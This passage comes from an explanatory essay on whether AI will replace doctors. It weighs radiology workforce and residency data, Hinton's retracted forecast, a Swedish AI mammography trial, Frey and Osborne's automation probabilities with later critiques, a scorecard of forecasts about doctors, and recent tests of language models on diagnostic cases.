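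Cases can rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as an aging population, or because AI makes care quicker and cheaper. Economists call the second effect the Jevons paradox when it is large enough to outweigh the saving. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons observed that England burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because they were worth using in more places. The Jerusalem Post's *AI will not replace the doctor* (October 2026) summarizes a *New England Journal of Medicine* article in which the physician Dhruv Khullar applies this to medicine. Cataract surgery and joint replacement became safer, quicker and less labor-intensive for doctors, so hospitals could offer them to more people. Khullar thinks it is a fallacy to assume that the amount of medical work is fixed and that machines can therefore only leave less of it for people.

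But the work may not grow enough to keep every doctor busy. Suppose the price of a scan falls by the same share, *s*, as the labor it requires, and each 1% fall in price leads to about *e*% more scans. The number of doctors needed then changes by a factor of (1 − *s*)^(1 − *e*). If *s* = 0.3, that means 16% fewer doctors when *e* = 0.5 and 20% more when *e* = 1.5. The paradox therefore requires *e* to be greater than 1, which is not guaranteed for every kind of care.

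### Hinton's forecast

Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method of training large neural networks, would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. He compared them to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down.

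The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage disagreed, and that he found the argument compelling himself. He now separates Hinton's prediction, that AI would do the diagnostic part of the job, from his advice to stop training people. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice depended on what else radiologists do. In the book *Prediction Machines*, Gans and his co-authors listed five roles that would remain for people in the short and medium term:

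- choosing which image to take
- using live images during procedures
- interpreting the machine's output
- training machines on new technologies
- overruling the machine, perhaps because of information it lacks

They did not assume that radiologists would fill these roles, since other specialists might be better placed.

Hinton corrected himself in the *New York Times* on May 14, 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists together to interpret most medical images. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* quotes him as saying that AI would make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy".

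This is a bigger retreat than it sounds, because the advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only if AI will replace them, not if it will help them work faster. The advice could have done harm. Training takes five or six years, and American programs take in more than 1,000 radiologists a year. If those programs had closed after Hinton's talk, the country would now be missing at least four classes, or about a tenth of its radiologists.

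### What happened to radiologists

The best-known account of why Hinton was wrong is Deena Mousa's article *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, published in *Works in Progress* in September 2025. Mousa, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, reported that American diagnostic radiology programs had offered a record 1,208 training places that year, 4% more than in 2024. Vacancy rates were also at a record high, and average pay was $520,000, up 48% since 2015.

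Her figure for training places is correct. NRMP's *Results and Data 2026 Main Residency Match* (2026), from the organization that matches new American doctors with training programs, gives the same number for 2025 and a higher one for 2026. The table combines NRMP's figures with AuntMinnie's (2026) figures for filled places, and leaves out the few places reserved for doctors who have already done some training.

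| Year | Places in diagnostic radiology | Of these, unfilled | Places in interventional radiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,129 | 1 | 168 |
| 2023 | 1,149 | 0 | 176 |
| 2024 | 1,162 | 4 | 188 |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 19 | 202 |
| 2026 | 1,239 | 25 | 238 |

The record is less impressive because most other specialties were growing too. Places in diagnostic radiology rose by 10% in four years, compared with 13% across all specialties. Interventional radiology, in which doctors use scans to guide procedures such as opening a blocked artery, grew by 42%. That fits the idea that hands-on work is harder to automate, although these programs started from a small base and may have grown for other reasons.

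The number of unfilled places is tiny but rising, and Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports fewer applicants than the year before. Tonie Reincke, an interventional radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she feared talk of replacement would put medical students off. The figures do not show why applications fell, but if she is right, the forecast could worsen a shortage of radiologists.

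The number of practicing radiologists has also grown, though estimates of the increase differ. A Yale study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* counted 34,328 in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022, a rise of 12%. Because the population grew too, the number per 100,000 Americans rose only from 11.1 to 11.5. The American College of Radiology, the specialty's professional body, reports growth of 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. Neither count goes past 2023, so the evidence for the last three years comes mainly from the job market.

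The job market for radiologists is still very good. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives average pay of $571,000 for 2025, up 9% in a year. Part of the increase since 2015 is inflation, as American prices have risen by about a third. RadBoard, a recruiting platform, counted 7,469 job postings in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. The total is nearly one posting for every five radiologists, although some jobs may appear more than once.

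Some of the vacancies exist because radiologists are leaving the profession. The College reports that the share who left each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022. HealthDay's *Current Radiologist Shortage Projected to Persist to 2055* (2025) reports that a research institute counted 37,482 radiologists enrolled to treat patients on Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans. In a workforce of that size, the increase would mean about 940 departures a year instead of 410. Demand has grown too, with radiology caseloads rising by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, and the College says imaging volume has grown faster than the number of radiologists.

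The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota uses AI a great deal. One of its radiologists helped to develop a tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney scan, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). Yet the clinic's radiology staff has grown by 55% since 2016, to 400, as Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports. The clinic is not typical, because it is famous and attracts patients from far away, but it shows that a hospital can find AI useful and still expand its radiology staff.

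### How much of the reading machines do

Machines have not yet done most of the reading in radiology, so radiologists' jobs cannot show what happens when machines do. This limits what can be learned from Gans's comparison of radiologists to a miner's canary. He thinks that if this exposed profession is alive and well, other workers should be more confident that AI will not displace them.

Mousa's figure of more than 700 cleared radiology models is out of date. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) put the number at 1,039 after a December 2025 update by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. RT Medical, which sells radiology software, counted 1,164 by the end of March 2026. Most of the products Mousa describes look for one finding in one kind of image, such as nodules in a chest scan. About 60% are for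 stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, conditions that account for a minority of scans. In 2024, an estimated 48% of radiologists used any AI.

Mousa also found that accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points when a hospital uses a model developed elsewhere. A radiologist told her about a model that mistook surgical staples for bleeding. These are weaknesses of the products on sale in 2025, and a general model that could describe a whole scan would not need a separate program for each question. There is also little evidence that existing products help patients. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports an August 2026 study that found only three of more than 1,300 cleared AI devices had been tested for whether they improve patients' health.

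Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that AI programs that detect problems can slow radiologists down, because someone has to check whether each detection is real. In that case *s* is negative. If a program adds 10% to the labor per case, the hospital needs 10% more radiologists for the same number of patients.

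An earlier generation of software was designed to help doctors read mammograms, the breast X-rays used to look for cancer. The FDA approved it in 1998 after good results in trials, Medicare paid extra for its use from 2001, and by 2010 doctors were using it for about 74% of American mammograms. But in a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, the seven clinics using the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer.

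Doctors may have trusted the cancer-detection software too much. In a 2004 experiment, 20 specialists who saw its prompts identified barely half of the cancers, while another group working without the prompts found 68% in the same films. The gap was widest for cancers the software had missed. In 2018, Medicare stopped paying extra for use of the software.

### The Swedish mammography trial

A much better result came from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual double reading or to screening with AI. The software determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them spot suspicious areas.

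Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those working without it. In both groups, 98.5% of the women without cancer correctly got a clear result, so the rate of false alarms was the same.

The trial's main purpose was to check that the AI group did not have many more interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The margin of error for that ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the lower rate with AI could be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher with AI, and the top of the range, 18% higher, falls just within that limit.

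The saving in labor came from having a second radiologist read fewer of the mammograms. According to a January 2026 report by ecancer, a news site on cancer research, interim results had shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload. If workload means the number of readings, the average fell from 2 per woman to 1.12, so about 88 of every 100 mammograms had only one reader. The saving cannot exceed 50% as long as a radiologist looks at every mammogram. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is usually no second reading to cut.

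This is some of the best evidence that AI can reduce doctors' work without harming patients, and the Jevons paradox is likely to be weak here. A screening program would need 79% more mammograms to offset a 44% reduction in work, but such programs invite women by age and at fixed intervals, so faster reading does not itself increase the number of mammograms. A health service could screen younger women or screen more often, but that would be a medical decision with its own drawbacks, including more false alarms. More probably, the radiologists would move to other scans, and the screening program would need fewer of them even if the hospital kept them all.

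### The change from film to digital images

Mousa cites the switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose within a year by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans, yet no radiologists lost their jobs, she writes. Imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Doctor visits did not rise as much, so doctors must have been ordering more scans per visit.

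Waiting time probably mattered more than price, since insured patients rarely pay the full cost of a scan. In departments that went digital, the typical wait for an X-ray report on a patient discharged from the emergency room fell from 76 hours to 38. A report that arrives after three days is often too late to help doctors decide what to do next. Whole-body CT scans after accidents, once rare, became common.

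The growth in imaging only loosely matches the productivity gains. When each radiologist handles 27% more cases, cases have to rise by 27% to keep everyone busy, so the 60% growth in imaging was more than enough. It was not enough to match the 98% gain for CT, though CT may have grown faster than imaging as a whole. The comparison also pairs one Canadian hospital with American national figures, and scanners were improving at the time. Still, it is a real case in which radiologists became much faster and demand kept up.

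How much labor AI could save depends on how much of the day radiologists spend reading images. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which reading took only 36% of their time, close to the 40% assumed above. They spent the rest supervising scans, talking to other doctors, teaching and choosing how to take each image. But some radiologists do little except read. Jeff Chang, who now runs an AI company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he used to read 150 to 200 imaging studies in a night shift. If reading fills 90% of the day, a 44% cut in reading time saves 40% of the labor, and cases have to rise by 66% instead of 21% to offset that.

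### Whether demand only delays the effect

All these figures are compatible with the view that machines will replace doctors and that rising demand has only postponed the loss of jobs. *92 million jobs will disappear. Will AI replace doctors?* (Ariel and Balicer, 2026) gives two examples of occupations that did disappear. "Computer" was once a job title for people, mostly women, who calculated artillery tables by hand, until machines took over the work and the name. Self-service elevators existed by about 1900, but operators kept their jobs for decades because passengers were afraid to ride without them. In 1920, an observer could have cited the operators' continued employment as proof that the machine would never replace them.

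Ariel and Balicer also describe how demand for doctors can disappear without automation. Tuberculosis doctors in Davos lost their patients when antibiotics made months in the mountain air unnecessary, a loss like the one Richard Susskind warned the neurosurgeons about. Antibiotics also led doctors to expect the end of infectious disease as a specialty, but it grew after AIDS and antibiotic-resistant bacteria appeared.

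Radiology forecasts support the replacement argument better than the example of elevators does. Becker's Hospital Review's *No end in sight for radiologist shortage* reports that the number of radiologists will grow by 25.7% between 2023 and 2055 if the number of training places stays the same. If Americans keep having scans at the current rate, imaging will grow by 16.9% to 26.9% by 2055. Because the projected growth in radiologists and imaging is so similar, the forecasters expected the shortage to continue.

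Suppose AI saves 18% of radiologists' labor at some point in those three decades. The work would then require between 4% fewer and 5% more radiologists than today, while the supply would be 26% larger. Unless faster reading led to many more scans, this fairly modest saving would turn the shortage into a surplus, even after hospitals filled their current vacancies. The current good job market for radiologists could therefore end, though perhaps not for years.

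Removing the last reader would save much more labor. At a panel on March 25, 2026, Mitchell Katz, a doctor who runs New York City's public hospitals, the largest such system in the country, said that hospitals could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI if they were willing to take on the regulations. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace* reports that he wanted software to read mammograms first and radiologists to check only the ones it flagged as abnormal. If the software passed 90% as normal, radiologists would have 90% less reading to do, and his hospitals would need ten times as many mammograms to keep the same radiologists busy.

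David Lubarsky, who runs a hospital group north of the city, told the panel that the AI his hospitals use is "actually better than human beings". He said that for women not at high risk, a negative result is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. That rate is low partly because few women who come for screening have breast cancer. The Swedish trial found about 70 to 80 cancers per 10,000 women, including those that doctors found between screenings. Even if Lubarsky's patients had half that rate, 3 misses would mean that the software had caught more than 90% of their cancers, compared with 80.5% for Swedish radiologists working with AI. He may have counted misses over a shorter period, which would make the software look better. The claim needs a published study before a hospital relies on it.

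Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, who practices in San Diego, said that any attempt to do without human readers "would immediately result in patient harm and death". AuntMinnie's *Radiology chief fires back over claim AI could replace radiologists* reports that Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called Katz's suggestion unrealistic and unhelpful. Neither side is neutral, because radiologists' jobs are at stake and hospital executives stand to save money. The Swedish trial does not settle the argument, because a radiologist read every mammogram in it.

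Katz was describing what he would do if the law changed, not what his hospitals were doing. Medicare and Medicaid, the public program for people on low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Hospitals that already use fewer radiologists to read scans because of AI are hard to find. The nearest examples are new "AI-native" practices, which organize their work around the software. They claim to make radiologists more efficient and sometimes to diagnose patients better, according to WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026).

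A radiology practice that uses AI might never dismiss anyone. If its radiologists can read twice as many scans, it can charge hospitals less and grow, while a competitor that loses the contracts stops hiring. With more than 7,000 jobs advertised, the first sign of replacement would probably be hospitals leaving vacancies unfilled.

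## How the forecasts of replaced occupations have scored

Radiology is one of hundreds of occupations that forecasters expected machines to change or replace. In 2014, journalists cited Frey and Osborne's 2013 study of 702 occupations in articles about the threat to doctors, although the study ranked physicians and surgeons among the occupations that computers were least likely to take over. Researchers have since compared the study with later employment, and the deadlines for some forecasts about doctors have passed.

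### From 70 judgments to 47 percent

Frey and Osborne began by reading descriptions of 70 occupations with a group of machine learning researchers, choosing only occupations they felt confident about. Drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department, they judged whether the best equipment of the day, given plenty of data, could do all the tasks in each occupation. They labeled each one 1 for yes or 0 for no. The 37 occupations labeled 1 included cashiers, taxi drivers and accountants, and the 33 labeled 0 included lawyers, waiters, and physicians and surgeons.

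A statistical model then extended these judgments to the other 632 occupations. It needed a description of each occupation in numbers, which came from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that rates how much of each skill or ability a job requires. Frey and Osborne picked nine of its ratings to represent three "bottlenecks", kinds of work that they expected machines to find hard:

- perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often the job involves cramped spaces
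- creative intelligence: originality and knowledge of the fine arts
- social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others

On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb is an example of a low level, and open-heart surgery is an example of a high level.

The model, a Gaussian process classifier, gives each occupation a score *f* and converts it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)). A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 0.85 gives 0.7, and a score of −5.47 gives 0.0042. The model assumes that occupations with similar ratings have similar scores. If *d* is the distance between two occupations' ratings, the influence of one on the other is proportional to e^(−*d*²/(2*ℓ*²)), where *ℓ* sets how quickly the influence fades with distance. The influence is 0.61 of its maximum when *d* = *ℓ* and 0.01 when *d*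 = 3*ℓ*. An occupation that resembles several occupations labeled 1 therefore gets a high probability, and one that resembles none of the 70 labeled occupations gets about 0.5.

Frey and Osborne tested the model by training it on half of the 70 occupations and having it predict the labels of the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits. The model gave an occupation labeled 1 a higher probability than one labeled 0 about 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The labels clearly followed a pattern in the ratings, but the test could not show that they were correct, because it checked the predictions against the group's own opinions.

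The last step was to count the jobs at each level of risk. Occupations with at least a 0.7 probability of automation employed 47% of American workers in 2010, or about 65 million people. Those below 0.3 employed 33%, and those in between employed 19%.

Frey and Osborne described the 47% as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", which would depend on wages, the price of equipment, the law and public acceptance. They are partly to blame for later misreadings, because they also wrote that high-probability occupations were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon".

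### Doctors at 0.0042

The study gave physicians and surgeons a 0.0042 probability of full automation, which is less than half of one percent and the 15th lowest of the 702 occupations. Dentists got 0.0044, registered nurses 0.009 and pharmacists 0.012. Recreational therapists got the lowest probability, 0.0028. The study therefore did not support the journalists who used it to suggest that doctors would soon be obsolete.

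The figure is weak evidence that doctors are safe, though. The group had labeled physicians, dentists and registered nurses 0 before the model ran, so the model largely repeated the group's own judgment. Podiatrists had no label and still got 0.0046, but the model could only have learned this from labeled occupations with similar ratings, probably doctors and dentists.

A label of 0 also meant only that machines could not do *all* of an occupation's tasks. Frey and Osborne could therefore give doctors a 0 while thinking that computers were already taking over diagnosis. The label would still be correct if a machine did all the diagnosing and hospitals needed far fewer doctors. Frey and Osborne said explicitly that their probabilities left out partial automation, which is the kind that matters most for medicine.

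### Flaws in the labels

In *Behind the headline number* (2019), the economists Coelli and Borland reviewed each step of the method and thought the labels were its weakest part. O*NET lists 17 tasks for accountants and auditors, including interviewing workers, conferring with company officials and recommending changes to a firm's operations. Coelli and Borland could not see how experts who knew this had agreed that a machine could do the whole job. They suspected that the experts had too little information, and that specialists in a technology tend to overrate its effects.

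They also objected to the assumption that data would be plentiful, since collecting information is a large part of many jobs. Of the 13 professional and technical occupations that the group labeled 1, 12 had average or above-average ratings for "getting information". The same assumption leaves out much of a doctor's work, such as taking a history, examining the patient and deciding which test to order. DeepQA had trouble with patients because nobody had collected the facts and written them up as a clue. The group labeled doctors 0 even though it had assumed away the work of collecting information.

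Coelli and Borland found that the 70 labels had no clear relation to any of the three physical ratings. Across all occupations, those requiring more dexterity had higher probabilities of automation. Frey and Osborne had expected the opposite, and a sketch of their theory used the surgeon as an example of someone whose skilled hands make automation unlikely. Doctors' low figure is therefore probably due more to persuading and caring for people than to surgery.

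The share of workers classed as at high risk depends heavily on the cutoff. Coelli and Borland, who leave out the self-employed, calculate that it is 64% with a cutoff of 0.5, 48% with 0.7 and 31% with 0.9. No reasonable cutoff would put doctors in the high-risk group.

The economists Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn estimated in 2017 that only 9% of American jobs were at risk. They based this on the tasks individual workers reported, because two people with the same job title may do different work. Coelli and Borland thought this approach was sensible but that it did not explain most of the gap between 9% and 47%. The survey data sorted occupations into just 39 broad groups, which blurred the differences between safe and vulnerable jobs.

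### What happened to the jobs at risk

Coelli and Borland also compared the probabilities with American employment between 2013 and 2018. Frey and Osborne had not forecast actual job losses, so Coelli and Borland used a lenient test of whether occupations with higher probabilities had grown more slowly than others.

Employment in high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4% over the five years, compared with 10.9% in the rest, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance. The relationship was clearer with the exact probabilities than with the 0.7 cutoff. An occupation with a probability of 1 grew 6.6 percentage points less than one with a probability of 0, but the probabilities accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in growth.

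Economists already had a simpler method, which sorts jobs by whether they are routine and whether they are mainly manual or mental. When Coelli and Borland controlled for these categories, the 6.6-point difference shrank to 2.7 points and could again be due to chance, so the elaborate model had added little to the older observation that computers take over routine work. Routine office and sales jobs had grown by about 1%, and the other groups by 11 or 12%.

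The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) summarizes a study of the same name by Georgieff and Milanez, which looked at 21 countries between 2012 and 2019. The study tested the OECD's own risk estimates, which are based on the tasks workers report and put 14% of jobs at high risk. These estimates did better as predictions, with employment growing by 6% in the riskier half of occupations and by 18% in the safer half. Health professionals, a group that includes doctors and nurses, had a low risk and the fourth-fastest growth of the 38 occupations.

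Food preparation assistants were an exception. They had the highest estimated risk, with about half of their jobs at high risk, but the second-fastest growth. Countries with more jobs at risk did not have slower employment growth overall. The OECD suggested that automation might also create work by making goods cheaper and increasing demand for them.

In July 2022 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published an article by Michael Handel on 27 occupations that well-known books and papers had used as examples of jobs under threat. Between 2008 and 2018 their combined employment grew by 7.5%, slightly faster than total US employment. The number of heavy truck drivers, whose work Frey and Osborne had expected machines to take over soon, rose by 8.9%. A few occupations shrank quickly, including telemarketers, by 51%, and computer programmers, by 41%. But the Bureau's researchers attributed the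 fall in telemarketers mainly to "do not call" lists and caller ID, and the fall in programmers mainly to work moving abroad.

Handel found that about 15% of occupations, which held 9% of jobs, had shrunk between 1999 and 2018 as fast as the 47% figure implied. Handel described that figure as a forecast that total jobs would fall by 47% in 20 years. Frey and Osborne had not forecast that, so even a careful government economist had mistaken potential automation for job losses.

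These comparisons all end by 2019, before the public had chatbots built on large language models. They are good evidence that the alarm of 2013 and 2014 was premature, but they can't show what the newer systems will do to employment. Frey and Osborne's forecast window of a "decade or two" also runs until about 2033.

### Frey and Osborne's second look

Frey and Osborne reconsidered their study in September 2023, ten months after the release of ChatGPT, but did not produce a new figure to replace the 47%. Frey told Meyer (2023) that "Generative AI is not yet an automation technology," meaning that systems that write text or make images still needed a person to check them.

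They thought that social intelligence remained a bottleneck to automation only where people meet in person. Frey (2023) wrote in *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets* that a machine can potentially do any task that someone can do remotely. They expected people to keep work that depends on long relationships, but not one-off transactions. They also expected firms to hesitate to rely on AI where mistakes are costly or irreversible.

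By this reasoning, some doctors are more exposed than others, a distinction the 2013 study could not make. A family doctor who has known a patient for twenty years would be fairly safe. A doctor who sees strangers by video, or a radiologist who reads scans at home, would be much more exposed. The serious consequences of mistakes protect all of them, but would protect them less if the machine made fewer mistakes than they did.

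Frey and Osborne also expected AI to help less skilled people do work that used to require an expert. Wages could then fall without many jobs disappearing, as happened to taxi drivers when Uber let more people compete with them. The Susskinds' nurse with a diagnostic program would have the same effect on doctors. This happens more slowly in medicine than in the taxi business because a nurse needs a medical license to practice as a doctor.

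These judgments were about the AI of 2023. Large language models have since outperformed doctors in some tests of diagnosis, and it is now less obvious that a person needs to be involved.

### The number of doctors since 2014

Handel also reported the American Medical Association's count of doctors who mainly treat patients. In 2014, 36,258 radiologists made up 4.40% of them, which puts the total at about 824,000. By 2019 the total had grown 5.6% to 870,264. The American population grew by about 3% in those years, so the number of these doctors per person rose.

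However, the count grew more slowly after 2014, at about 11% per decade. It had risen by 27% between 2000 and 2014, or about 19% per decade. AI probably did not cause the slowdown, because hospitals had hardly begun to use it. In 2017, only two American hospitals had adopted Watson for Oncology.

The number of doctors also responds slowly to changes in demand because training one takes at least seven years. Most doctors who began practicing in 2019 had entered medical school by 2012, the year of Khosla's essay. Training plans are an earlier indicator, and the 13% rise in training places across all specialties between 2022 and 2026 suggests that hospitals did not expect to need far fewer doctors.

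Pay should react even sooner, since employers with too many applicants do not have to raise it. Radiologists' average pay rose by 9% in 2025, but radiology is a single, unusually well-paid specialty, and its staff shortage is weak evidence about family doctors.

The Bureau's count of surgeons, excluding eye surgeons, did fall by 30%, from 54,500 in 2008 to 38,200 in 2018, but Handel thought robots were probably not the cause. The number had already fallen by 8% between 1999 and 2009, and a review of the research had found no clear advantage for robotic surgery, which cost more and took longer. Surgeons also operate the robots. The Bureau, which has no interest in selling technology, had projected a 17% rise for the decade.

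### Scoring the forecasts about doctors

Some forecasts were about what machines would be able to do, and others were about how much doctors would be needed. The first table covers the forecasts about what machines would be able to do.

| Claim | Date | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khosla: software will give useful second opinions | January 2012 | 2015 to 2019 | Hospitals bought Watson for Oncology for this, but nobody showed that patients did better | Partly right |
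| Khosla: a phone will give a far more accurate opinion than the average physician | January 2012 | 2022 to January 2027 | Not true in 2022; language models have since beaten doctors in some tests | Not quite due, and may prove right |
| Frey and Osborne: machines are very unlikely to be able to do the whole of a doctor's job | September 2013 | None; "perhaps a decade or two" | Machines still cannot examine and treat patients without people | Right so far |
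| McAfee: Watson will soon be the world's best diagnostician, if it is not already | 2014 | "Soon" | IBM never showed this and stopped offering its main cancer product in 2020 | Wrong |
| Gates: great medical advice will be free and commonplace | February 2025 | 2035 | Free chatbots answer medical questions, with mixed results | Not yet due |

The second table covers doctors' work and jobs.

| Claim | Date | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
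|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khosla: machines will replace four out of five doctors | August 2012 | None; "someday" | More doctors in 2019 than in 2014, and more training places since | No sign of it, but no date to miss |
| Khosla: automated care will displace up to 80% of doctors' diagnostic and prescription work | By 2015 | 2025 | Doctors still did most of both | Wrong |
| Grey: there will be less need for general doctors | August 2014 | None | No sign of a fall in demand | Impossible to score |
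| Alan Greene: a child born today will rarely need a doctor for a diagnosis by adulthood | 2014 | About 2032 | People still usually go to a doctor | Not yet due |
| Susskind and Susskind: machines, less-expert people and new kinds of experts will replace most professionals | 2016 | "Within decades" | Not so in medicine | Not yet due |
| Gates: people will not be needed "for most things" | February 2025 | 2035 | Not so in medicine | Not yet due |

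Hinton's forecast about radiologists belongs with these, and he has conceded that he got the timing wrong.

McAfee's claim, which as Business Insider quoted it was about Watson itself, has proved the least accurate. In 2015, four years after the quiz, IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* reported that the expected revolution had not come. Robert Wachter said in the article that nobody would call Watson a world-changing technology. Greene, the chief medical officer of a start-up building a diagnostic device, was more careful. The website Hacking with Care quotes his belief that "something like Watson" would soon be the best diagnostician in the world. A later system could still become that, but after more than a decade it would not be "soon".

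Khosla's forecast about the phone has held up much better than his reputation among doctors would suggest. Whether or not the forecast fully comes true, he was right that ordinary people would have a powerful medical adviser in their pockets, but he seems to have overestimated how much new data it would need. He expected it to depend on vast new records from patients' genes and wristbands, whereas large language models learned mostly from text, much of it written by doctors and researchers.

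He gave dates for what software would do but mostly avoided them for doctors' jobs. The exception was his forecast that "up to 80%" of the work would be displaced by 2025. Strictly speaking, displacing 5% would satisfy that wording, but nobody would have noticed a forecast that modest. Even in radiology, where AI products are most common, doctors still did most of the reading.

Khosla's more recent forecasts sound friendlier, but they still imply a need for far fewer doctors unless demand for care grows enormously. *Will AI Replace Doctors?* (Battelle, 2025) reports that he said at a 2024 health conference that AI would soon make medical care essentially free and let doctors extend their knowledge and care five to ten times as far. If each doctor can look after five times as many patients, the same patients need 80% fewer doctors, the figure that caused the outrage in 2012. At ten times as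 many, the reduction is 90%. Doctors would keep their jobs only if people used five to ten times as much care. Free care would certainly increase demand, though probably not by that much in a country where most people can already see a doctor.

### What Gates predicted

The most widely reported recent forecast came from Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, on *The Tonight Show* in February 2025. He said that great doctors were rare and that great medical advice would become "free, commonplace" over the next decade, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI will end scarcity of medical expertise, Bill Gates says*. He also said that people would not be needed "for most things".

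In the remarks that Becker's and eWeek quoted, Gates talked about the price of expertise, but the press turned them into a forecast about doctors' jobs. eWeek titled its article *Bill Gates Predicts AI Will Replace Many Doctors, Teachers Within 10 Years* (2025), and by September Battelle was quoting "replace many doctors" as Gates's own words. The press had done much the same to WellPoint's claim about lung cancer treatment twelve years earlier. The headline is only a guess at what Gates believes, though a fair one, since doctors would presumably be among the people not needed for most things.

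Free advice could become commonplace without putting doctors out of work. Someone whose phone identifies a suspicious mole still needs a person to remove it, and might otherwise have ignored it for years. Good advice would also spare some people a visit to the doctor, such as those with a cough that will pass. Doctors could end up with more patients or fewer, depending on which effect is larger, and that can't be inferred from Gates's forecast.

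Fortune (2025) reported that he also envisioned a working week of perhaps two days within ten years. For doctors, this would be very different from the future in the headlines. If AI cut the work by 60%, hospitals could dismiss 60% of their doctors, or keep them all and have each one work two days a week instead of five.

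## Whether AI can now treat patients without a doctor

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than two years after IBM stopped offering Watson for Oncology. Large language models have since done better than doctors on written cases and at least as well at making diagnoses from hospital records. Researchers have also tested them in working clinics, and Utah has started a program in which one renews prescriptions. There is much less evidence that the models make patients healthier, and almost none about what happens when no clinician checks their work.

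### Written cases

Researchers still test AI on diagnostic exercises from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, as INTERNIST-1's builders did. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard-led team gave 143 recent exercises to o1-preview, which OpenAI had released in September 2024, and asked it to list possible diagnoses. Two doctors scored the lists. The right diagnosis was on the list in 78% of cases and came first in 52%. Some of the answers might have been in the model's training data, but it did nearly as well on cases from after that data ended (74%) as on older ones (80%).

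In smaller tests, the team compared o1-preview with doctors who had worked on the same cases in earlier studies. Some of those doctors could consult GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and the rest had only their usual references. The table gives median scores.

| Test | o1-preview | GPT-4 alone | Doctors with GPT-4 | Doctors with usual references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cases about treatment and next steps | 89% | 42% | 41% | 34% |
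| Six cases about diagnosis | 97% | 92% | 76% | 74% |

The lead on treatment is far too large to be due to chance. The gap between o1-preview and the doctors on diagnosis could just about be due to chance, because there were only six cases. In another test, the model was not significantly better than doctors at listing the diagnoses most dangerous to miss. An early version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), claimed superhuman results in every experiment. The team dropped "superhuman" from the final title.

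These cases supply the facts in advance, as Watson's exam questions did. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, turned 304 of the journal's cases into an exercise that also tests how well a doctor or machine gathers the facts. The doctor or machine starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and decides when to stop. A second language model holds the case file and reveals only the information requested. If the real patient never had a requested test, this model makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would be a hint.

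Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks for errors. Using OpenAI's o3 model, MAI-DxO was right in 80% of cases and spent an average of $2,397 on visits and tests. Human doctors were right in 20% and spent $2,963. But o3 without the panel was right in 79% and spent $7,850, so for this model the panel mainly saved money.

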